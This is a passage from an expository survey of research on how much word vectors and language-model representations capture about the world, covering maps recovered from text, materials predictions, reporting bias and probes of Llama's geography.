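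These nine offsets were only roughly parallel. On average, the cosine similarity between one offset and the mean of the other eight was 0.53, compared with 0.10 for offsets from different properties.

Unlike a probe, semantic projection learns nothing from the ratings, which served only to check the result.

The median correlation of 0.47 conceals a wide range:

| | recovered fairly well | recovered badly |
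|---|---|---|
| **animals** | wetness 0.79, size 0.67, danger 0.60 | intelligence 0.08, weight 0.07, loudness -0.08 |
| **weather** | danger 0.79, wetness 0.51, temperature 0.47 | |
| **cities** | danger 0.71, religiosity 0.46 | size 0.14, cost -0.16 |
| **sports** | indoors or outdoors 0.65 | speed 0.03 |
| **mythological creatures** | danger 0.72, size 0.70 | |

The highest correlation, 0.94, was for how male or female first names are. When two items were compared on a feature such as size, temperature or danger, the vectors' order matched people's 65% of the time in the median experiment, where guessing would give 50%. People's ratings were very consistent, so most of the mismatch comes from the vectors and the method. The choice of vectors also matters, since word2vec's median correlation was only 0.33.

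*Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018), the first version of the study, lists every word used. Snow, sleet, hail and frost were among the 37 kinds of weather, so the figure of 0.47 for temperature covers them. Ice, rock and powder were not in any of the categories.

The list also suggests why some combinations did better than others. The scale for wetness ran from "wet", "water" and "ocean" to "dry", "country" and "land". Whales and camels are easy to separate on this scale because it reflects where an animal lives as much as how wet it is. The scale for weight ran from "heavy", "fat" and "thick" to "light", "skinny" and "thin". "Light" also has a meaning unrelated to weight, and people are more likely to call a pig fat than to call an elephant fat. A failure on weight may therefore come from the words that define the scale and not from a lack of information in the vectors.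 Grand and colleagues leave the reasons for the variation to future work.

The vectors predicted the sizes of mythological creatures such as dragons, gnomes and titans slightly better than those of real animals. Dragons do not exist, so the vectors and the people who rated the creatures must both have got a dragon's size from stories. The ratings for real animals such as whales and mice are also beliefs, although true ones. The experiment therefore shows that word co-occurrences contain much of what people commonly believe about things. Finding out whether they contain facts requires comparing them with measurements.

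### Maps from newspapers

Places are a good test because their positions are known exactly and few newspaper articles state them. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, expected neighbouring cities to appear in the same texts. Memphis, for example, should appear with Nashville more often than with Chicago.

They took the 50 largest cities in the United States (with three slips in the list) and samples of 3 to 5 million words from each of three newspapers of the mid-1990s. Their method had four steps:

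1. Apply latent semantic analysis to the paragraphs, which gives each word a vector of 300 numbers.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between every pair of cities.
3. Place the 50 cities on a flat sheet so that similar cities lie close together and dissimilar ones far apart. This technique is called multidimensional scaling.
4. Compare the two coordinates on the sheet with longitude and latitude.

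| | longitude | latitude |
|---|---|---|
| **Wall Street Journal** | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| **New York Times** | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| **Los Angeles Times** | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| **28 students in Memphis** | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The students marked the cities from memory on a blank sheet. Their estimates were much better than the newspaper-based ones on each coordinate. On a measure combining both coordinates, however, the students scored 0.56, not significantly better than the 0.28 to 0.53 for the newspapers. *Grounding the ungrounded* (2014), a later paper from the same line of research, also treats text-based estimates as inferior to human ones, and improves the text-based ones by measuring co-occurrence in other ways.

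The correlations are modest, but the articles were not about geography. They may arise because news stories often open with the name of a city and its state, which could make Memphis and Nashville look alike because Tennessee follows both. Louwerse and Zwaan checked this with a trillion words of web text, counting only how often two cities appeared within four or five words of each other. The correlations were 0.36 for longitude and 0.32 for latitude. The newspaper format can't explain these correlations, but getting a similar result from direct co-occurrences took a collection about 250,000 times larger.

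Multidimensional scaling fixes only the distances between the points, so the recovered map could be upside down or a mirror image, and Louwerse and Zwaan needed the real coordinates to discover that its first direction corresponded to longitude. The map also has distortions that come from the newspapers. Text from the Los Angeles Times gave less accurate positions for western cities than text from the two New York papers, but more accurate positions for midwestern ones. The students, too, were less accurate about their own part of the country.

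The text reflected a city's size more clearly than its position. The number of times a newspaper named a city correlated with the city's population at 0.61 to 0.85, compared with only 0.51 for the students' guesses. But this information is in the word's frequency, which cosine similarity is designed to ignore. This may partly explain why semantic projection recovered city sizes so badly.

*Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) applied the same approach to Tolkien's novels and recovered the layout of the fictional cities of Middle Earth from how often their names occur together. The newspaper map of America is accurate because journalists write about real journeys, companies and football matches that connect real cities. A program that has only the text cannot determine which map describes a real place.

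It is less clear how much such a map depends on cities appearing together. When Karkada and colleagues blanked out every co-occurrence between months of the year, the circle survived, since words such as ski and beach still linked each month to its season. For places, *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, which controlled the co-occurrences experimentally, found that traditional models could reproduce a map only if the names of the cities occurred together directly, while a model that stores individual passages could do so even when they did not. Perhaps no words link cities to their locations as ski and beach link months to seasons, at least in texts as controlled as these.

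Because simple counts can produce a rough map, researchers use static vectors as a control when they look for maps inside large language models.

### Materials nobody had tried

Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) asked whether word vectors can contain facts that nobody has yet written down. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, they trained word2vec on about 3.3 million abstracts of scientific papers published between 1922 and 2018. The vocabulary included chemical formulas, which the program treated as ordinary words.

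The resulting vectors agreed with a good deal of chemistry. The five formulas closest to LiCoO2, a common material for the positive electrode of lithium-ion batteries, were all positive-electrode materials too. When Tshitoyan and colleagues projected the vectors of the chemical elements into two dimensions, the arrangement resembled the periodic table. The offset method correctly answered close to 50% of questions such as "NiFe is to ferromagnetic as IrMn is to what?" (the answer is antiferromagnetic).

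The main experiment concerned thermoelectric materials, which turn a difference in temperature into electricity. Some formulas had vectors close to that of the word thermoelectric even though no abstract mentioned the two together. Tshitoyan and colleagues treated these as predictions. In effect, they used the values that compression had filled in for empty cells of the co-occurrence table.

It is often easy to see why a cell gets filled in. The compound CsAgGa2Se4 had never appeared alongside "thermoelectric", but its vector fitted with "chalcogenide" (a class of compounds containing sulphur, selenium or tellurium), "band gap" and "optoelectronic". Many good thermoelectrics are chalcogenides, nearly all have a band gap, and they overlap heavily with the materials used in optoelectronics.

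Tshitoyan and colleagues checked the predictions in three ways:

- **Against physics calculations.** They ranked 7,663 compounds that no abstract linked to thermoelectricity. The ten highest had a calculated power factor, one component of how well a thermoelectric performs, that was on average 3.6 times that of all the candidates and 2.4 times that of known thermoelectrics.
- **Against laboratory measurements.** For 83 materials with measured values, the ranking from the vectors had a correlation of 0.59 with the measured power factor. The physics calculations reached only 0.31.
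- **Against later research.** They trained separate vectors on the abstracts published before each of 18 cut-off years, from 2001 to 2018, and took the top 50 predictions from each. Within five years, researchers were eight times as likely to have studied one of these as a thermoelectric as they were to have studied a randomly chosen material that nobody had tried.

The third check is the most famous. It is also the hardest to interpret, because it measures whether scientists studied a material, not whether the material performed well. Scientists read the same abstracts and make the same connections, so the vectors may partly have predicted what people would think of next. The advantage also shrank to three times when the comparison was limited to materials with a calculated band gap, which an expert would have known to look for. One of the top five predictions from the abstracts before 2009,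 CuGaTe2, was identified as a thermoelectric in 2012 and is among the best known. Two others were suggested as good thermoelectrics eight or nine years after the prediction, and nobody had studied the remaining two by 2019.

The comparison with laboratory measurements has a different weakness, since some abstracts probably reported how well those 83 materials performed. The comparison with physics calculations avoids both problems because it used compounds that no abstract had connected with thermoelectricity, and a quantity that doesn't depend on what researchers choose to study. It covers only ten compounds but is good evidence that the vectors held information about physical properties that no single abstract stated.

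Scientists had already measured the crystal structures and band gaps and reported them in abstracts that use technical terms consistently. The vectors combined facts from many papers, so this does not show that co-occurrences reveal the physics of materials nobody has examined. Ordinary writing about snow is much less thorough, because its writers aren't trying to describe snow.

### What goes without saying

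Many studies have found that word vectors learned from text hold plenty of encyclopaedic information but tend to miss the obvious, concrete properties of things. For this reason, *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) reviews and rejects the argument that writing contains enough of what its writers have perceived for a model of meaning to do without sight and touch.

Rubinstein, Levi and colleagues, in *How Well Do Distributional Models Capture Different Types of Semantic Knowledge?* (2015), asked whether word vectors can predict that bananas are yellow. They trained classifiers on four kinds of vector to predict taxonomic properties of concrete nouns (what kind of thing something is, such as an animal) and attributive properties (what it is like, such as its size or colour). With all four kinds of vector, the classifiers did poorly on attributive properties and better on taxonomic ones.

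Lucy and Gauthier (2017) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Distributional Representations Ready for the Real World?* They asked whether a model that discusses collisions with walls is limited by its lack of physical experience. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) reports that they found the vectors captured perceptual features less well than encyclopaedic and taxonomic ones.

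This difference is unsurprising given how word vectors work. Animals of all kinds eat, sleep, breed and die, so their names share many neighbours. Bananas, canaries and taxis share little besides a colour, so yellow contributes little to their vectors compared with everything that separates them. This may also explain why Grand and colleagues had more success with size. They compared animals only with other animals, which removed most of the differences unrelated to size.

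*A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models* (2018) tested word vectors on a broader range of information. The vectors predicted social and cognitive information about concepts quite accurately, emotional information less so, and information about perception, movement, space and time least reliably. Some perceptual information can still be recovered from text. But the target values recorded how important an attribute is to a concept, not the attribute's value, so a model could do well by predicting that colour matters for snow without predicting that snow is white.

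One cause of the gap is reporting bias, the difference between how often people write about something and how often it occurs. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, pointed out that "murdered" is far more common in web text than "blinked", although people blink thousands of times a day and hardly anyone is murdered. Writers leave out what their readers already know. Most sheep are white, but "black sheep" is a much more common phrase than "white sheep", so a program that chose the colour more strongly associated with sheep could easily choose black.

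PMI doesn't correct for this. It adjusts for how common the words sheep, black and white are in the text, but the result still describes the text rather than actual sheep. More text doesn't help either if its writers leave out the same things.

The whiteness of snow, the usual example, is one of the less troublesome cases. People seldom remark that the snow in front of them is white, but they do write that other things are as white as snow, and the fairy tale of Snow White puts the two words side by side. The vectors may therefore associate snow strongly with white, though partly because of a character's name. Better examples might be that snow is wet when it melts in your glove, or that it weighs more than it looks when you shovel it, since people mention these facts only when they have a reason to complain.

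Grand and colleagues suggest two further causes. Speakers of a language may use many different words for the same sensation, as often happens with smells, so each word appears in fewer contexts and has a noisier vector. People may also talk about some sensations more than they write about them, and word2vec and GloVe are trained only on written text.

### What blind adults know about animals

Studying people who have never seen can help show how much language can convey about appearances. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) compared how 20 adults blind from birth and sighted adults ordered animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour.

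Blind and sighted people agreed substantially, though not perfectly, on everything except colour. This is surprising because when Kim and colleagues asked sighted people to describe the animals, they found colour the easiest property to put into words. If blind people learned about animals by remembering descriptions such as "elephants are grey", they should have known colour best.

Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and how it lives. Some of the mistakes fit this explanation. Blind participants tended to think bats had the texture of mammals, which is right, but the shape of birds, which is a reasonable guess about an animal that flies. Colour is hard to infer this way because closely related animals can have different colours. Reporting bias would also help explain the result, since sighted people who can easily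 name an elephant's colour have little reason to mention it in conversation.

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019) replied in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* that word co-occurrences in text contain more information about appearance than Kim and colleagues had thought. They found that similarities between the animals' word vectors partly predicted how both blind and sighted people had judged the animals' appearance. On this view, blind people may learn about animals' appearance from patterns in language, even if no one describes the animals to them.

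Kim and colleagues replied in *Inference is key to learning appearance from language* that inference matters for word vectors as much as it does for people. The two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests. Robin and sparrow have similar vectors because people write similar things about small garden birds, and small garden birds have similar shapes. A prediction of shape from these vectors would usually be right even if no text ever mentioned a beak. Such a prediction uses vector similarity to infer shape from kind, and like human inference, it fails when things of the same kind look different.

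Grand and colleagues also cite evidence that people born blind know which colours are similar and can tell apart verbs of seeing such as look and glance.

The studies of blind adults show that language can convey a great deal about appearances, at least to a person. They are weaker evidence about word vectors, because the participants had learned from much more than text. A blind adult has stroked a dog, heard birds fly off and felt how large a horse is. Inferring that an unfamiliar animal has fur requires knowing what fur is, which blind people know from touch.

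### One word for snow and ice

Vectors also depend on which words a language has. English has separate words for snow and ice, but many languages don't. The Hawaiian word *hau*, for instance, covers both, along with frost and dew.

In *Languages Support Efficient Communication about the Environment*, Regier, Carstensen and Kemp (2016) combined dictionaries and other reference works with climate records and Twitter posts to examine whether a language's use of one word for both snow and ice depends on the weather. Languages that do this tend to be spoken in warmer places, apparently because people there have less need to talk about either. The vocabulary therefore reflects the local climate, but a shared word doesn't distinguish loose flakes from a solid block.

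A static vector for such a word pools the uses of snow and ice, in the same way that the vector for powder pools skiing and cosmetics. In the first toy table of PMI values, the neighbours were cold, sprinkle and slab, with ice at (2, -1, 1) and snow at (2, 1, -1). Suppose a language has one word for both and people use it equally often for each. Averaging the underlying ratios and taking the logarithm again gives:

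- cold: both ratios are 4, so the PMI stays at 2.
- sprinkle: the ratios are ½ and 2, which average 1.25, a PMI of about 0.32.
- slab: the ratios are 2 and ½, which again average 1.25, a PMI of about 0.32.

The combined vector is (2, 0.32, 0.32). It still places the word firmly among cold things, but it is neutral between loose and solid. The offset snow - ice no longer exists, so nobody can use it to get from rock to powder. If the language still has separate words for rock and powder, its vectors may still contain the contrast between loose and solid, but not for frozen water.

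Snow and ice do not change with the number of words a language has for them, and speakers of a language with one word for both can tell them apart by touch as well as speakers of a language with two. They can also describe the difference with a phrase such as "the soft kind". A program with one static vector for each word of the one-word language has no separate vector for the soft kind.

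## Do the vectors inside large language models show more?

The static vector for powder is the same in every sentence and combines the word's uses in writing about skiing, muskets and cosmetics. A large language model computes a new vector for each word in each sentence, and it is trained on far more text than most static vectors are. Its vectors might therefore hold relations and facts that word2vec and GloVe vectors lack. Some researchers have even reported finding a map of the world in them.

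### One word, two vectors

Every token, which is a word or a piece of a word, starts with its stored vector, so at first powder has a single vector, as it does in word2vec. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-2-7B, a model that Meta released in 2023. Each layer adds two updates to it:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention update + feed-forward update

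The attention update brings in information from other words. The layer scores how relevant each earlier word is to powder and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then transforms each earlier word's vector to pick out part of it, and averages the results using these weights. A layer does this several times with different weights, one set for each attention head. A small network calculates the feed-forward update from the current vector alone.

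The table gives invented vectors whose three positions stand for cold, looseness and gunfire.

| | cold | loose | gunfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| **powder (stored vector)** | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **skiers** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **musket** | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **snow** | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose that in "The skiers sank into the powder", an attention head puts a weight of 2/3 on skiers and the rest on words that contribute nothing. The update is (2, 0, 0), and the vector for powder becomes (3, 2, 1). In "He loaded the musket with powder", the same weight on musket gives powder the vector (1, 2, 3). The stored vector for powder has a cosine similarity of 0.79 with snow. This rises to 0.96 in the skiing sentence and falls to 0.52 in the musket sentence, while the value for looseness stays the same in both.

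Models that generate text, such as Llama and GPT, use only earlier words when they adjust a word's vector to its context. In "The powder in the musket was damp", musket comes after powder and can't affect its vector, so only the vectors of later words can carry the information that the powder is gunpowder.

After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with a stored vector for every token and converts the results into probabilities for the next token. A contextual vector therefore both describes the text so far and helps predict what comes next, so much of the information in it may have little to do with the meaning of the word at that position.

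### Capitals by addition

Since a contextual vector is a sum, one of the terms might work like the offset between a country and its capital. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found an example in GPT2-Medium, a small OpenAI model with 24 layers. They showed the model one worked example, the capital of Somalia, and then asked for the capital of Poland. After each layer, they applied the model's final step to see which word it would produce if it stopped there. After layers 15 to 18 that word was Poland, and from layer 19 onwards it was Warsaw.

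Merullo and colleagues found that the feed-forward network in layer 19 of a language model added a vector that changed the running prediction from Poland to Warsaw. When they added the same vector in another text, where the running prediction was China, the prediction changed to Beijing. The offset method subtracts one word vector from another outside any network, so it can only show how the vectors are arranged. This experiment is better evidence about how a model gets its answers, because the network itself produced the vector and adding it in another text changed the prediction.

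The shift often failed, though. The researchers tried it on strings of nonsense that contained a country but no hint about capitals, such as the words table, mug, free and China repeated. On average, the right capital rose from about tenth place in the predictions to third, and it came first in only 21.3% of cases. Similar vectors put the right answer first 53.5% of the time for capitalising a word and 7.8% of the time for forming the past tense. In about 37% of the country cases the added vector had no real effect, and occasionally it led to the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. In GPT-J, a larger model, only the capitalising vector had a strong effect.

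Merullo and colleagues found the mechanism only for relations that pair each word with one other word, which are also the relations that suit static offsets. They didn't find it when the answer was already in the prompt, since attention can then copy it.

A later theoretical paper, *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025), argues that if a model can extract a vector for the task, adding it to any word vector that belongs to the task should give the right answer. The additive structure is an assumption of the argument, which models an answer's vector as the sum of a part for the task, a part for the particular answer and some noise.

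Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, ran the old offset method on the contextual vectors of Llama-2-7B. They placed each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to", and checked, for example, whether the vector nearest to Athens - Greece + China was Beijing. With the raw vectors, the arithmetic worked 47% of the time. They attribute the failures to the word's spelling, first letter and grammar, which a contextual vector also holds and which interfere with arithmetic on meaning.

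Earlier work found that some attention heads copy the meaning of a previous word, while others copy its exact form. Accuracy rose to 80% when Feucht and colleagues combined the weights of 80 meaning-copying heads into one transformation and applied it to the vectors. A transformation built from the heads that copy exact forms did better on questions such as coding - code + dance, where the answer is dancing.

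These scores can't be compared with word2vec's, because the candidate answers were only the words in the same set of questions, not a whole vocabulary. But the candidates included the question's own words, and on some grammatical relations the wrong answers were often these words, as Linzen found with static vectors. The fixed phrase mattered most for ambiguous words, such as "real", the name of Brazil's currency. Accuracy on currencies was much lower without "You will have to pay in" before each word. Context can therefore repair one defect of static vectors, but the offset method still can't represent opposites, since possible - impossible would have to equal impossible - possible.

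### Water words and thermometer readings

All of these analogies need parallel offsets. Two sets of vectors could also correspond in a looser way, with the same internal arrangement but no direction in common. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, looked for this in Google's small model Gemma 2 2B. They compared 18 expressions for water with temperatures, and assigned each expression a typical temperature in degrees Celsius:

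| ladder | from colder to warmer |
|---|---|
| **states of water** | ice at -10, slush at 1, dew at 10, fog at 10, puddle at 12, steam at 105 |
| **weather** | hail at -5, snow at -5, frost at -3, sleet at 0, rain at 10, steam at 105 |
| **described water** | icy at 1, cold at 8, cool at 15, room-temperature at 21, warm at 35, hot at 55, boiling at 100 |

The experiment had four steps:

1. Take the model's internal vectors while it processes short passages that feature snow, average them, and subtract the average for passages without any water. This gives one vector for snow. Do the same for the other water expressions and, with sentences such as "The thermometer reads about -20 °C", for every whole degree from -20 to 110.
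2. Within each ladder, subtract the vector for a colder expression from the vector for a warmer one. Cowley and colleagues call this difference a move. It is an offset between two members of the same set. The move from icy water to boiling water has a counterpart in the move from 1 °C to 100 °C. There are 49 such moves.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between every two water moves, which gives 1,176 numbers, and between every two temperature moves.
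4. Rank each list of 1,176 numbers and measure how well the two rankings agree.

The method never compares a water vector directly with a temperature vector. A toy version with invented numbers shows why this matters:

| water move | vector | temperature move | vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **icy to cold** | (1, 0, 0, 0) | **1 °C to 8 °C** | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| **cold to hot** | (1, 1, 0, 0) | **8 °C to 55 °C** | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
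| **hot to boiling** | (0, 1, 0, 0) | **55 °C to 100 °C** | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

The first and second water moves have a cosine similarity of 0.71, as do the second and third, while the first and third have a similarity of 0. The temperature moves have the same three similarities, pair by pair. But every water move is at right angles to every temperature move, so the two sets point in unrelated directions even though they have the same internal arrangement.

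Gemma's vectors show a less exact version of this. In the tenth layer, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.62. To estimate the correlation expected by chance, Cowley and colleagues shuffled the temperatures among the expressions 5,000 times. The average correlation was 0.31, and 95% of the shuffles gave a value below about 0.41. The chance level is well above 0 because two moves that share an endpoint, such as icy to cold and icy to hot, tend to be similar however the temperatures are assigned.

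The directions were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.07 between a water move and its matching temperature move. Even within the water set, the similarity between moves averaged only 0.16, so neither set has a single direction for "warmer". The offset method would fail here, since adding "boiling water" − "icy water" to the vector for 1 °C would barely shift it towards 100 °C.

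The result held in all nine layers tested, and in two models with 32 billion parameters, OLMo and Qwen. The same method found matching arrangements in three common metaphors, which treat arguments as war, ideas as food and importance as size. The evidence was weakest for ideas as food, and it was no longer statistically significant in Gemma's tenth layer once the researchers removed one poor pair of vectors. Comparisons between professions, such as doctor, patient and clinic with lawyer, client and law firm, mostly failed, and only two of ten pairs of professions beat chance.

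The water result is some evidence that words for water carry information about temperature even in passages that give no numerical temperature. For several reasons, it is uncertain how much more the result shows.

The experimenters themselves paired fog with 10 °C and slush with 1 °C, and then checked that this pairing fits better than random ones. They did not search for the best pairing, which they say would have taken too much computing power. The experiment therefore doesn't show that anyone could work out from the vectors alone which expression goes with which temperature.

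The passages also describe things other than water. One passage for snow describes a bakery at opening time, with frosted windows and the scent of winter on customers' coats. Averaging over the whole passage puts these cold-weather words into the vector for snow. Agreement was already 0.56 in the first layer tested, where a model has done little to combine words, so a good part of it may come from ordinary word associations. Repeating the comparison with static vectors would help show whether it does.

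The vectors for temperatures may not be very good either. Cowley and colleagues checked each vector by adding it to the model's internal vectors while the model was writing and seeing whether the concept turned up in the text. This worked well for water expressions. But in a shortened version of the check covering water expressions and both temperature scales, 153 of the 400 vectors failed at every strength. Leaving out the weakest vectors did not change the main result.

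The result is a correlation, so it doesn't show that Gemma uses the arrangement when it answers a question about ice. Cowley and colleagues say that showing this would require tracing the calculation inside the network.

### Moving along the curve

For simpler sets of words, there is evidence that the arrangement of the vectors affects the model's output. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day comes four days after Monday?" They averaged the internal vectors for all questions with the same answer and drew a smooth curve through the seven averages. The curve was a loop, as one would expect for a cycle such as the week.

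The researchers then replaced the model's own vector with points along this loop. As they moved along the loop from one day to another, the model's answer passed through the days in order, for example from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. When they moved in a straight line between the same two points, as adding an offset does, the answer jumped between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes an unrelated word became more likely than any day.

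The pattern was similar for months, letters and ages. For months, the distance along the curve between two vectors correlated at 0.89 with how different the model's answers were, compared with 0.53 for the straight-line distance. This is the kind of causal evidence that the water experiment lacks, though days, months, letters and ages all have an obvious order and the questions depended on that order. Wurgaft and colleagues also report the link between arrangement and output for more complex arrangements that a language model picks up from its prompt, and for positions in a simulated environment inside a video model.

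### A map of the world

The best-known claim about facts inside these models concerns geography. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places through Meta's Llama-2 models and saved the vector for the last token of each name. They trained a probe to predict latitude and longitude from these vectors, then tested it on places left out of its training.

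Gurnee and Tegmark measured the probes' accuracy by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always giving the average, and a negative value is worse. The probes reached 0.91 on the largest model, which has 70 billion adjustable numbers, and 0.88 on Llama-2-7B. They did much worse on places within New York City, reaching 0.36 on the largest model. Accuracy rose through roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Louwerse and Zwaan had already recovered a rough map of 50 American cities from newspapers, so the novelty was the scale and precision. Gurnee and Tegmark took their results as evidence that the models learn more than "an enormous collection of superficial statistics".

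They raised an important objection to their own method. A model might represent only which country each place is in. The probe would then learn where the countries are from its training data and produce a good map, even though the model contained none.

To test this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training. For each place, they measured the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, the share rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when countries were left out, so the probe got worse but stayed far better than chance. It tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own, which the probe must learn to convert into latitude and longitude.

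Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons whose activity followed latitude, longitude or date. Fixing one date neuron at different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book came out, so the model uses at least some of this information. They conjecture, but say they have not shown, that these pieces belong to a fuller model of the world.

### The same map from static vectors

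Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, asked how much of this map needs a language model at all. He trained the same kind of probe, on the same places, with static vectors. For one version he averaged the GloVe vectors of the words in each name. For another he used entity vectors, which give every Wikipedia article a static vector of its own, computed from the words around links to the article and from the articles it links with. The word Paris has one GloVe vector, but the city in France and the city in Texas have different entity vectors. These are the results for the 5,984 test places that have an entity vector:

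| | R², latitude | R², longitude | typical (median) error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GloVe, average of the words in the name** | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| **static entity vectors** | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| **Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model** | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| **Llama-2-7B** | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km |

Static word vectors therefore account for half of the variation in the coordinates, with no processing of the name beyond averaging. The vectors that Llama-2-7B stores for tokens, before any layer has changed them, did about as well as GloVe. Barenholtz also looked for the words that indicate position. British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred" have vectors closer to the names of eastern places, and the names of American universities such as Purdue are closer to western ones.

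Much of the language model's advantage comes from placing names in the right country. A predictor that is given each place's true country, and always answers with the average position of the training places there, scores 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is better than Llama. Within countries, Llama's predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with true longitude. GloVe's had almost none, at 0.06 and 0.05.

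R² makes the two kinds of vector look more alike than they are, because a few very large errors dominate it. The entity vectors match Pythia on R², but their typical error is twice Pythia's and more than three times Llama's. Llama's vectors also contain some finer geographic information that the static vectors lack. When Barenholtz removed from Llama's vectors everything that country membership or the static vectors could predict, a new probe could still partly order places within a country by latitude and longitude, with correlations of 0.46 and 0.39.

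The hardest test was to leave out a whole continent. Every method then did worse than always guessing the average position. With the Americas missing from the probe's training, Llama's typical error in longitude was 152 degrees and GloVe's was 142, when the largest possible error is 180. The probe had to extrapolate far beyond its data, because it had learned from almost no places at American longitudes. The failure shows that the probe gets much of its geography from its own training, but the model may still have a map. The probe could fail in the same way if the model's own coordinates were good but the conversion into degrees differed between continents.

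Barenholtz similarly concludes only that an accurate probe is not enough to show that language models have an internal model of the world, not that they lack one. His comparison also gives the entity vectors an unfair advantage, since each already belongs to the correct place, while a language model has to work out the place from its name. Both the entity vectors and the list of places come from Wikipedia. The largest language model he tested was Llama-2-7B, but the strongest claims concern larger ones. His comparison also doesn't apply to experiments that change a model's internal vectors and observe the output, such as the one with the date neuron.

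He applied the same control to claims about feelings. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had reported that the internal vectors of 25 language models separate sentences about pain from carefully matched sentences about other things. For a randomly chosen pain sentence and control, the models' vectors score the pain sentence higher 91% to 100% of the time, and averaged static vectors do so 85% to 88% of the time. He could also use static vectors to identify which of twelve emotions a character felt in 41% to 51% of short stories, when a random guess would be right about 8% of the time. The instructions for the stories forbade naming the emotion, but a story about grief that never uses the word still shares much of its vocabulary with other stories about grief.

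In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used a commercial language model to represent each State of the Union address from 1988 to 2019 as a single vector. They subtracted the vectors of early addresses from those of late ones, as Grand and colleagues did with cold and hot. The positions of the speeches along the resulting line recovered much of their order in time. Shared vocabulary could also explain some of this result, even if the model does not represent dates, because the words presidents use change with the news.

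### What models answer about touch, taste and movement

All of these studies read numbers inside a model, but researchers can also ask a model questions and compare its answers with people's. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features...*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models rate about 4,442 words, using almost the same instructions given to human volunteers. The models rated, for example, how much people experience a flower by smelling it and how exciting the word is. Two of the models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, were trained on text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images.

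The models' ratings agreed well with people's on qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word is, with correlations above 0.5 on most of them. Agreement was weaker for the senses and weakest for movement, at least in the two OpenAI models. Xu and colleagues also checked whether each model agreed with individual people about as well as people agree with each other. With four models and several qualities in each group, the counts were:

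| group of qualities | examples | comparisons where the model did about as well as a person |
|---|---|---|
| **not tied to a sense or body part** | pleasantness, excitement, size | 16 of 28 |
| **senses** | sight, touch, smell | 4 of 24 |
| **movement** | hand, foot, mouth | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 accounts for all six successes on the senses and movement. The two text-only models had none, but Gemini, which was also trained on images, had none either, so images alone can't explain GPT-4's lead. In their commentary *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) point out that the two models trained on images did better than the text-only models on qualities related to vision. GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, including its training text, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of images. All four models are now several generations old.

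The questions were also undemanding, because a smell rating records only how strongly people associate a word with smelling. A model could rate flower highly without having any information about what a flower smells like. The text-only models still did worse than people on these ratings.

Static vectors seem at first to do better. In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) trained probes to predict human ratings of words on six senses and five parts of the body, one of the sets of ratings that Xu and colleagues used. With word2vec vectors, the average squared error was 0.015, compared with 0.028 for always giving the average rating. GloVe and BERT, an earlier Google language model, did almost as well. Errors were lowest for taste and smell, possibly because most words have nothing to do with either, so the ratings hardly vary.

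The two results are compatible. The probes learned from human ratings of about 24,000 words before predicting the rest, whereas Xu and colleagues gave their models only the instructions. A probe can also find information in a vector that a model doesn't use when it answers a question. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that further training on some of the human ratings improved language models' answers. The training may have taught the models to use information they already had, or given them new information about how people use the scale.

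Like static vectors, both comparisons also ignore context. The human ratings give each word one set of numbers, so powder has a single score for touch whether it means snow on a ski slope or gunpowder in a musket. Gupta and colleagues computed BERT's vectors for words outside any sentence. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* addresses this problem with human ratings of ambiguous words in context, which researchers can compare with contextual vectors for the same uses.

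## Could the pattern of relations alone reveal which word names which thing?

In the tests on maps, animals and temperatures, the researchers knew which vector belonged to which word. If someone deleted the words and kept only the distances between the vectors, could anyone still work out which vector is the one for snow?

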